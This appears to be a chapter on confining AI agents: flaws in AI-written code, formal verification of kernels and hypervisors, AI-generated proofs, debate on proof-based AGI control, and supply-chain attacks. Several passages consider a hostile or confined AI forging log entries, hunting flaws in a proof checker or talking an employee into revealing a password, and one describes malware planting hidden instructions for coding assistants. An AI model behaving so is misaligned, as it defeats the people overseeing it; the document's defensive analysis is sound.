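AI wrote 25% of Google's new code at the end of 2024, according to Aitel and Geer. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that the share was 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving the result. Sostav's *96% инженеров «Яндекса» используют ИИ при написании кода* (2026) reports that Yandex, the Russian technology company, puts its share at 90% of new lines in November 2026.

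Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells Claude as a programming tool, stated in its prospectus for a stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution and that nobody outside the company has verified several of its internal metrics. The prospectus also states that each engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026). This figure may matter more for security, because people probably couldn't read all of that code line by line.

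Nobody has measured the share of code written with AI across the whole industry. In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their code in 2025.

### Flaws in AI-written code

The *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) from Veracode, which sells security testing, found that AI models avoided the flaw being tested for in 56% of tasks, up from 55% in its first report. The latest round covered 11 new models and 80 tasks. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 68% of tasks, while six of the others passed between 50% and 53%. Tests of this kind use tasks where a known flaw is a real possibility, so the 44% failure rate does not apply to AI-written code in general.

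Pass rates varied widely by type of flaw. Models passed 83% of tasks that risked SQL injection, where text from a visitor becomes part of a database command, but only 12% of those that risked log injection, where such text forges entries in a program's log. An AI-written logging tool could therefore let a confined agent add false entries to the record of its own actions, even if the tool is in a memory-safe language.

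Field data give lower rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Schreiber and Tippe's study of 7,703 GitHub files that their developers had credited to AI. The study detected at least one flaw in 12.1% of the files, and Python had the highest rates of any language. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), by contrast, tested seven AI tools and found high or critical flaws in the vast majority of the samples. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Many public files do nothing risky, and automatic detection misses flaws. As Aitel and Geer note, a count also doesn't show how many flaws an attacker could reach.

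Some of these flaws reach released products. Researchers at Georgia Tech look for signs of AI authorship behind published vulnerabilities. They traced six new CVE entries to AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026). Their own tally, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* (2026), stood at 78 on 24 March, after a scan of 46,831 advisories. That tally is a minimum, because signs of AI authorship can be removed. One of the researchers told The Register, in *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026), that a single AI-built program had more than 300 advisories, but the team could confirm AI's role in only about 20 because most traces of AI were gone. Nobody can turn the tally into a rate or compare it with human work without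 knowing how much AI-written code is in use.

The best-controlled evidence concerns how old flaws spread into new code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) deleted the code at 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory flaw had once existed, then asked AI agents to write it again from a description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. They then built each result and ran it on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

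All five models, including the two newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code nearby was insecure. The average drop was 35.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% secure to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The tasks were chosen because they had a known flaw and similar code nearby, so the result shows how strongly agents follow examples but not how often they write insecure code in ordinary work.

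This complicates Google's advice to leave old code alone. An old C file with a missing check may pose little risk itself but still serve as a pattern for new code. Writing the new code in safe Rust would prevent the memory errors, but other mistakes can carry over. In a second test, Sun and colleagues had agents write web applications in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, next to finished applications they didn't need to consult. Secure finished applications raised the share of results that were both correct and secure by 4.4 percentage points on average, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4.

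When agents were asked to review their own insecure code, they identified the error in about 70% of cases. A separate review step is therefore worth having, but it would still miss some errors, so a developer who wants agents to write secure code should also fix the insecure examples they are likely to copy.

AI also writes more and more of the configuration for servers and networks, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns of wrong settings, exposed secrets and excessive permissions in it. A sandbox's configuration files determine which services the AI can reach. They are usually short enough for a person to read in full, and should be among the last things a developer lets an AI write and approve.

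## Proving a small core correct

Testing can only show that a program worked on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification for every input. Klein, Andronick and colleagues illustrate the difference in *seL4* with a line of C that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Two tests, one with 4 and 2 and one with 8 and 16, run every instruction in the line and pass. But the line fails on −1 and 0, because it then divides by zero. Anyone trying to prove that the line never fails would get stuck on that case and find the bug.

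### The parts of a proof

The specification states what the program must do. For a single operation, it often takes the form "if P is true beforehand, Q is true afterwards". The model is a mathematical description of the program and the machine it runs on, including what each instruction does to memory. An invariant is a statement that is true when the system starts and that every operation keeps true.

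The proof connects these, and a program called a proof assistant checks each step. Both large systems described below rely mainly on a proof assistant named Isabelle/HOL. *Isabelle/HOL* explains that in a typical proof assistant, only a limited part of the code can create a theorem. A mistake elsewhere may prevent a proof from being completed, but it shouldn't let a false one pass.

Large projects usually prove security properties of a short, abstract specification, then prove that the real code does only what the specification allows. This second step is called refinement.

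### One rule, proved for every operation

A hypervisor hands out memory in pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. To keep virtual machines apart, it must never let the same page belong to two of them. Let own(v) be the set of pages that virtual machine v may use, and let free be the set of pages that are available to give out. The rule is that, for any two different virtual machines v and w:

own(v) ∩ own(w) = ∅

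At the start, every page is free and no virtual machine owns anything, so the rule holds. We must still show that no operation can break it.

| Operation | Check | Change | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give page p to v | p is in free | p moves from free to own(v) | no other machine owns p |
| Take page p back from v | p is in own(v) | p moves from own(v) to free | no other machine owns p |
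| Shut down v | none | all of own(v) moves to free | no other machine owns any of these pages |
| Pause v | none | neither set changes | the code really leaves both sets alone |

The proof fails on the first row. The operation checks that p is free, but nothing in the rule prevents a free page from also belonging to some other machine w. The invariant therefore needs a second part, which is that no free page has an owner:

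free ∩ own(v) = ∅ for every v

The proof for the first row now works. Since p was free, no machine owned it, so giving it to v creates no overlap. Each operation must also preserve the new part of the invariant. When v gives up p, the original rule guarantees that v was its only owner, so p has no owner once it is free. Shutting down v repeats this for each of its pages. Because the invariant holds at the start and every operation preserves it, it holds after any sequence of operations, including any that an attacker in control of a virtual machine might choose.

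Suppose a programmer writes the code that takes page p back from v but forgets to remove p from own(v). A test that gives out a page, takes it back and checks that it is free will still pass, but the proof will fail because p is now free and still has an owner.

The C code that pauses a machine doesn't manage memory, but it also needs a proof, because a stray write in it could damage the page records. Having to check such unrelated code is a large part of why verification takes so much work. Klein and colleagues proved about 80 invariants for their kernel, including that no two objects overlap in memory, and had to show that the rest of the kernel preserved them.

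Even a complete proof of the rule leaves gaps. The rule doesn't require the hypervisor to erase a page before giving it to its next owner, so one customer could read another's old data. A processor may also keep using an old copy of the page records after the hypervisor has changed them. And if two processor cores run the first operation at once, both may find p free and give it to different machines, unless the code makes one wait.

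### seL4

seL4 is a separation kernel that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, which is written directly in a processor's instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took about 200,000 lines of proof script, or more than 25 for each line of code. Testing and student projects had already turned up 16 bugs in the C code, and verification then found another 144.

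Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that the first proof took 11 person-years, not counting tools that later projects could reuse. Design, programming and research on new methods brought the total to about 25 person-years. People verify a small kernel rather than Linux because verification effort, according to Heiser, grows with the square of the specification's length. A specification ten times as long would need about a hundred times the work.

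The 2009 proof showed that the C code does what the specification requires. Later proofs showed that the specification enforces three security properties. An application can't change another's data without permission, learn it without permission, or take away another's resources. A separate tool now checks that the finished machine code matches the C, so on supported processors nobody has to trust the compiler. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the project, says the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors is also complete. The proofs now total well over a million lines.

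The seL4 proofs still apply only to a kernel running on a single processor core, which is a serious restriction for a server. seL4 also leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to other software, so a developer who wants to confine an AI agent would probably run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it. The developer would then have to check whether the proofs cover virtual machines on the type of processor they are using.

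Carmaker NIO uses seL4 in electric cars, and hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference failed to break into a drone that ran on it. European rules may widen its use. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), June Andronick, who heads both the foundation and a company that sells verification, reports that the current draft of the EU security standard for operating systems includes formal verification. Earlier drafts didn't mention it, so the maker of a verified kernel would also have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors.

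### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

The Nitro Isolation Engine brings this kind of proof to a large commercial cloud. This small Rust component sits beneath the main hypervisor on Amazon's Graviton5 servers. According to Mulligan's *Nitro Isolation Engine* (2025), it controls the tables that determine which physical memory each virtual machine can reach, much like the page sets in the example above. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it to touch a customer's memory, so an error in that other code shouldn't break the isolation.

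Amazon announced the engine in December 2025 with about 260,000 lines of models and proofs. By its general release in 2026, the total was about 330,000, according to a conference abstract by Chong, Dockins and colleagues. They proved that the verified operations follow their specification, always finish and never make a memory error, and that operations on one virtual machine don't affect another's private data.

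The confidentiality proof compares two runs that differ only in the private data of one virtual machine. An observer outside that machine must see the same thing in both runs, apart from information the system deliberately releases. If the runs looked different in any other way, the observer could learn something about the data.

In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. This is generous, because the proofs cover only part of one component. They include the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, but not yet the management of devices attached through PCI, the standard connection for network cards and graphics chips. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. So far the evidence is Amazon's own account, though the company plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

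| | seL4, 2009 | seL4, 2026 | Nitro Isolation Engine, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 7,500 lines of C | about 10,000 lines of C | Rust, size not given |
| Models and proofs | 200,000 lines | over a million lines | about 330,000 lines |
| Compiler | trusted | output checked on supported processors | trusted |
| Hardware | trusted | trusted | trusted |

### Where verified systems still fail

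The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that since 2009 nobody has found a place where seL4's verified code departs from its specification. It also cites outside tests of CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. Researchers used about six years of processor time to generate test programs meant to expose errors in C compilers. Of the compilers they tested, only CompCert, in a development version from early 2011, never produced wrong code. Proofs seem to remove the errors they cover, which leaves failures in whatever they don't cover.

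**Wrong specification.** WPA2 encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, and the exchange that sets up its keys was proved secure in a paper published in 2005. The proof showed that the key stays secret, but did not cover how often a device installs it. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), Vanhoef and Piessens tricked devices into installing the same key again, which let them decrypt traffic without learning the key. No proof can completely rule out a wrong specification, because people's expectations of a system are informal. Proving more properties of a specification only makes it more likely to be right.

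*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. All came from false assumptions, mostly where verified code met unverified code.

seL4 has had the same problem. seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists three security fixes from July 2026. One flaw let a program with enough privileges crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm processors. Another could corrupt the value of one processor register when the kernel switched between programs. Both affected verified versions and both were in steps that the proofs take for granted. The crash was possible in every earlier release, so the claim that verified code has had no errors since 2009 was true while the verified kernel could still crash.

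The third flaw let an attacker escape from a virtual machine on Intel-type processors and run code with the kernel's full privileges. The virtual machine could trigger it only with help from the program that manages it. The flaw was in a version of seL4 that has no proof, but a buyer who had heard only that seL4 was verified could easily have been running that version.

A software proof holds only if the hardware behaves as modeled. Rowhammer breaks that assumption by repeatedly accessing rows in a memory chip to flip bits in nearby rows. Speculative execution leaks data through effects the model leaves out. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's confidentiality proof covers storage channels in the kernel but not timing channels. It therefore doesn't rule out covert channels that work through the load on the machine.

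Devices that write directly to memory are another risk, because they can overwrite the kernel without passing the processor's memory checks. On seL4, either the drivers for such devices need their own proof, or other hardware has to restrict what the devices can reach. This matters particularly for AI, since the graphics chips that run large models access memory this way.

The list of assumptions is still much shorter than the code users would otherwise have to trust. For seL4, it includes about 340 lines of assembly on Arm and 1,200 lines of start-up code. People can review these by hand, and the project concentrates its tests on parts like them. Anyone relying on a verified system should ask for this list and check that their own processor and settings match those the proof covers.

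### How far AI can write the proofs

Verification has been rare because proofs take so much work, and AI is quickly reducing that work. In earlier work on seL4, GPT-4 proved about 27% of 340 selected theorems. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 7 billion parameters that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. The two sets of theorems differ, so this is only a rough measure of the improvement.

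The system in He, Li and colleagues' *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proved 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems. It asks a model for one proof step at a time, repairs steps that the proof assistant rejects, and abandons an approach when it finds a counterexample. Experts who worked with the system had to write 71.1% less of the proof on average. General models did badly without this help. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed on a sample theorem that a person had proved in three steps, partly because they used supporting theorems that don't exist.

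Coding agents based on newer models have done far better. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 whole theorems to prove in Coq, another proof assistant. The agent could choose its own method and had up to 30 attempts at each theorem, seeing Coq's error messages after each failure. It proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. The Nitro team also used Iris to verify its locks. Earlier AI systems for Coq had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their tests.

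This result probably overstates how well an agent would do on a new project. People had already written the theorem statements and arranged them in a workable order, which is a large part of the job. Iris is also public and dates from 2015, so the human proofs may have been in the model's training data. A better test was a set of 72 theorems that nobody had carried over from Coq to Lean, another proof assistant. The agent proved all 72 too, though the Coq versions already existed.

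*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a proof that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built over about 96 hours. The proof shows that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs that finish. It is about 7,800 lines long according to the abstract, or 6,000 according to the introduction. People guided the agent but wrote none of the proof. The agent had a template, a human proof of a related stage that had taken experts several months. It also found that the template's method for programs that never finish would not carry over, and proved a counterexample.

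Writing the code as well as the proof is sometimes called "vericoding". Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested this in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), using models older than the agents above. Given formal specifications, the models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny's tools find much of the proof automatically.

A wrong proof from an AI does little harm, because the proof assistant rejects it. The larger risk is that the AI proves the wrong thing. Kan and colleagues therefore block their agent from adding assumptions, skipping a proof, or changing or dropping a theorem. If an AI writes the specification too, a person has to read it closely. This is feasible for a small core, since seL4's simplest specification is about 3,000 lines long. If the AI may be hostile, running the proof through a second, independent checker would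 also be sensible, because the AI would have reason to look for a flaw in the first.

### Can proof control an advanced AI?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. They start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and one proof checker is only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write programs along with proofs that the programs are safe. Special hardware would run only programs with a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect hostile AIs to find the vulnerabilities that remain without such proofs.

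They don't expect to prove much about neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy. They propose using the networks to discover knowledge and methods, then turning these into ordinary code that can come with a proof.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds accepts that AI should help write verified software, but thinks the larger claims for verification go too far. Even a small model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. He also doubts that ordinary code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people would still want to run neural networks. Proving that an action is safe also requires a sufficiently accurate model of the world. For example, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety before making anything. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would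 take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection in an essay that *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes and answers. He points out that the guarantee for the verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander covered the code but not the landing, and a faulty transistor could still have ended the mission. He also argues that a proof about the physical world needs detailed data on the world's starting state, and would at best hold for short periods.

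The reply defends related proposals in which a checker approves an AI's actions only if they are safe according to a mathematical model of the world. It argues that such a model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it can't predict the exact temperature. A guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of failure. If measurements start to differ from the model, a monitor can switch control to a simpler backup system, so even guarantees that cover only a short time can help.

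This is a good answer for a machine with a few measurable limits, such as a pump or a reactor vessel. It is much weaker for an AI that talks to people or designs molecules, because nobody knows how to write down a reliable limit on the harm it could do, and a monitor detects changes only in what it measures. The claim in the reply is also weaker than Tegmark and Omohundro's. It is that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it will certainly work or is the only path.

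The two sides disagree much less about software boundaries, where the rules concern memory, files and messages that a computer can represent exactly. But people can easily overestimate what even these specifications cover. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. An AI that talked an employee into revealing a password and then logged in with it would satisfy that specification.

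### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that verifying an AI is impossible in principle. Rice's theorem shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to the question of whether a program will cause harm.

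No program can always determine whether running another program would harm people. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P, and write a new program that first simulates P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when P finishes, so the checker could also determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

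The argument holds only for a checker that must give the right answer for every program. A developer can instead reject any program that doesn't come with a valid proof. This excludes some harmless programs, just as Rust's compiler rejects some code that would never cause a memory error, but developers can design their programs to make a proof possible. Klein and colleagues proved that every call to seL4 finishes, even though no method can determine this for all programs.

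A software boundary also doesn't depend on predicting what the AI will do, because the proof about memory pages holds for every possible sequence of requests the program inside could send.

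## Checking code that comes from others

Even a developer who proves a small core correct will take most of the code around it from other people. The programs that start a sandbox, filter its traffic and keep its logs all rely on third-party code, and so do the tools that build them. If an attacker can alter any of this code, the developer will install the attacker's code as part of the sandbox's boundary, so the attacker doesn't have to find a flaw in it.

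### How a program is assembled

Developers share code as packages. A program's direct dependencies are the packages its developer chose. Its indirect dependencies are the packages that those depend on, directly or through other packages. If every package depends directly on four others, one direct dependency brings in four packages at the first step, 16 at the second and 64 at the third, for a total of 84 if none overlap.

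*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that installing an average package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who control what a project releases. A program with several direct dependencies usually requires trusting more of both. If each of the 39 maintainers had an independent one in a thousand chance of losing control of their account in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8%.

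A registry is a public store of packages, and almost anyone can add to it. PyPI, the registry for Python, receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). When a developer installs a package, a tool picks a version of each dependency, downloads them all and often runs some of their code immediately.

Most projects then use a build server, which fetches the source code and dependencies, compiles and tests them, and often publishes the result. To publish, it needs credentials that let it release software in the project's name. Automatic updates deliver the new version to users, often without anyone deciding to install it. Attackers can enter at any of these steps, and in the main cases since 2020 they have used nearly all of them.

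### SolarWinds: an altered build

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells network-monitoring software called Orion. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attackers had broken into the company's network by January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that in October 2019 SolarWinds shipped an Orion update containing test code the attackers had modified, without anyone noticing.

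In February 2020 the attackers put a program on the build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how it waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a backdoored version, and restored the original when the build ended. It first checked that the original was the expected version, because a mismatch could have broken the build and led developers to investigate. A developer who read the source code before or after a build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed and shipped the compromised Orion software.

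Customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June 2020. The backdoor stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, then contacted the attackers. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received it, but that the attackers broke into fewer than 100, chosen for their intelligence value. Nine US federal agencies were among them.

The security firm FireEye found the first evidence of the attack in November 2020, about eight months after the first infected update, while investigating a break-in on its own network. SC Media reports that SolarWinds had already received two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, appeared to be related to the attack.

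### XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it. Other accounts, probably run by the same person or group, pressed the project's volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan eventually got permission to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor.

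The XZ backdoor let anyone with a certain private key run commands on an affected machine through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. Several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts services on Linux, and systemd loaded XZ's code. OpenSSH itself doesn't use XZ, so someone who checked only its listed dependencies would have missed the connection.

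Most of the hostile code was in two compressed files that looked like ordinary data. The build script that extracted it was only in the release archives Jia Tan prepared, not in the project's public code repository. The script extracted the code only during certain builds for common Linux systems.

About five weeks after the release, Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, was investigating slow performance on a test version of Debian when he noticed that remote logins used far more processor time than they should and caused errors in a memory-checking tool. He traced the problem to XZ, and the backdoor became public on 29 March 2024. By then it had reached development versions of major Linux distributions but few machines in regular use. If it had entered their stable releases, whoever held the key could have logged in to a large share of the world's servers.

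### The npm worm: stolen credentials

In September 2025 a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud appeared on npm. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched their machine for credentials. If it found one that allowed publishing to npm, it released infected versions of that person's packages, and anyone who installed those could spread it further. Developers reported the worm within about a day, but the US agency CISA counted more than 500 affected packages.

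Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes one of the imitations that followed, a set of 19 packages with names close to those of popular tools, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The packages stole credentials and changed the settings of AI coding assistants so that the attacker could send the assistants hidden instructions to read private files and pass them on.

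ChainDrop, which also used stolen publishing credentials, is the largest worm so far by the popularity of the packages it affected. Muncaster (2026) reported it in August in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. The two billion figure is the packages' normal monthly traffic and doesn't show how many people installed an infected version.

### 2026: from a security scanner to GitHub

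A campaign by a criminal group called TeamPCP is a stronger candidate for the most serious case of 2026, because each theft made the next one possible and the chain reached companies that build AI. It began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Akamai reports that the group stole an access token through a misconfigured automated job in Trivy's project and used it three weeks later, in March.

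LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. It is a Python package that passes a program's requests to AI models from different companies, and it often runs on machines that hold keys for all of them. The attackers used Trivy to get LiteLLM's publishing token, and on 24 March they uploaded two versions that stole credentials. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked the files. Willison (2026) cites a lower count of 46,996, based on the assumption that the files were available for only 46 minutes.

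According to Trend Micro, people noticed the malware because a bug in it kept starting new processes until their machines crashed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock, a security firm, later linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains.

In May the group compromised TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries, without stealing a publishing credential. An attacker proposed a change to the project, and an automated job ran code from the proposal before anyone had approved it. That code left altered files in a cache that the real release process later used. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the release process then published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Outside researchers detected them within roughly 20 minutes.

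Those 20 minutes were enough for the group to gain access to the system of a developer who worked on Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's VS Code editor. A week later, a malicious version of the extension appeared. ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) reports that an employee of GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, had that version installed. A developer's blog post, *GitHub confirms internal repository breach via poisoned VS Code extension*, adds that the employee's editor updated itself during the 11 to 18 minutes when the malicious version was on Microsoft's marketplace.

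The attackers claimed to have taken about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub called the claim "directionally consistent" with its own findings (Help Net Security, *TeamPCP breached GitHub’s internal codebase via poisoned VS Code extension*, 2026). The company had no evidence that the attackers had reached customer information stored elsewhere.

Mistral AI, Grafana Labs and OpenAI were victims too. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware ran on two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials from code repositories. Those repositories also contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but replaced them all, so Mac users had to update their OpenAI apps.

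Attackers have kept targeting AI developers' tools. On 8 October 2026 researchers found malware in the package that developers install to use Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in sandboxes. The malware ran on developers' machines and servers as they installed the package, and those machines may hold the credentials that a sandbox is supposed to keep away from an AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the malware did not breach the sandboxes.

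A second malicious release of LiteLLM came out on 21 October. LiteLLM's developers believe the attacker took the necessary tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server that was open to the internet. They have seen Claude Code put users' GitHub tokens into responses, which LiteLLM can then log.

In November an attacker hijacked the PyPI package for Agent Framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI blocked the first malicious version after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker uploaded another, which stayed up for about eight minutes. Together, the two versions may have been downloaded only about 150 times.

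### Fixed versions and delayed updates

A lock file lists the exact version of every package a program uses, directly or indirectly, with a hash of each one. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file changes. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match, so it won't install a new malicious release until someone updates the list. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations in March took the newest version. Of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% had no version limit that would have excluded LiteLLM's malicious releases.

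But everyone has to update eventually, and a lock file can't show whether the new version is safe. An installer can be set to ignore any release younger than, say, three days, which gives other people time to find malware. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM files in under three hours. Axios, a JavaScript package with over 100 million weekly downloads, carried malware for about three hours when a North Korea-linked group compromised it in March, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI was introducing such a delay when the TanStack attack happened, but the two affected devices didn't have it yet. OpenAI says the delay would have prevented the infections.

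Even if everyone waits to install new releases, someone may still notice malware in them, because security companies scan releases as they appear. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that three such companies caught the Agent Framework malware. But some of the quick discoveries happened largely because the attackers made mistakes. LiteLLM's malware crashed machines, and TanStack's maintainers acknowledge that the malware in their packages could have gone unnoticed for much longer if it hadn't broken some tests. Malware can also delay its activity. The fake npm packages waited 48 to 96 hours before starting the second stage of the attack on most machines, and the SolarWinds backdoor waited two weeks.

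A delay can also hold back urgent fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Two common update tools skip the delay for security fixes by default.

### What a signature shows

To sign a program, its maker computes a hash of the file and transforms the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. This protects users from downloads altered in transit. A signature shows who released the code, but not that the code is harmless. SolarWinds signed the backdoor along with the rest of Orion, so the signature was valid. If someone steals the private key, as could have happened at OpenAI, the signature doesn't even show who released the code.

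A build service can sign a record, often called provenance, of which repository and automated process produced a package. If an attacker uploads a package from their own computer with a stolen token, this record will usually be missing, and an installer that requires it can refuse the package. Registries also offer "trusted publishing", which replaces a project's permanent token with one that expires soon after each build, so an attacker who finds the token weeks later can't use it. LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack.

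TanStack already had it, and every maintainer used two-factor login, according to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*. The malicious packages still carried valid build records, because TanStack's real release process had produced the packages. NVD's *CVE-2026-45321*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, notes that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow. Eight days later the campaign put out 639 malicious versions of other packages, and VentureBeat reports that these also had valid records.

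Build records are useful only if someone compares them with what they should contain. In LiteLLM's October release, the build record for the container image named the source as Berri-AI/litellm, but the real project is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. An installer that accepted any valid record would have accepted the image, while one that required the correct repository name would have rejected it.

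### People and component lists

Second-person review means that nobody can release code alone. PyPI recommends that projects require a person to approve each release, which could have stopped TanStack's release process from publishing by itself. In LiteLLM's October attack, however, the attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second account to approve the release and a third to delete the records. Because one attacker can control several accounts, approval is much more secure if the approver has to touch a physical security key.

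A tired volunteer with no colleagues has good reason to welcome help from a stranger, and Jia Tan exploited that weakness. Paying maintainers gives them more time to read contributions, and members of a small team can check each other's releases. But SolarWinds had paid developers, and pay doesn't stop a worm from stealing someone's token, so paying maintainers mostly helps against attackers who try to join a project.

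A software bill of materials is a list of every package in a product. It lets an organisation find out quickly whether it uses a package that turns out to be malicious, though it doesn't block an attack. Malicious packages can stay in circulation long after they are discovered. In August 2025, Binarly, a firmware security company, found at least 35 ready-made Linux images on a public site that still contained the XZ backdoor. Debian's developers chose to leave their images up as historical copies.

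The table shows whether each defence would probably have kept the malicious code from reaching a user, judging by how each attack worked. LiteLLM's March release and the npm worm share a column because both relied on stolen publishing tokens.

| Defence | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | npm worm; LiteLLM, March | TanStack | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed versions | until next update | until next update | yes | yes | yes |
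| Three-day delay | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Component list | no | no | no | no | no |
| Signature | no | no | no | no | no |
| Build origin, checked | no | partly | if the project used it | no | yes, for the container image |
| Second-person approval | no | perhaps | yes | probably | no |
| Paid maintainers | no | perhaps | no | no | no |

"Partly" for XZ means a rule to build releases only from the public repository would have kept out the altered script. Jia Tan could then have tried to put the script in the repository, where other people would have been more likely to see it.

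The easiest defences, using fixed versions and waiting briefly before updating, work against all the recent thefts of credentials but do very little against the two patient attackers. A developer protecting something a government might want needs more. For SolarWinds, the most direct check would have been to rebuild the program on an independent machine and compare the results, which requires reproducible builds.

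### Does open source help?

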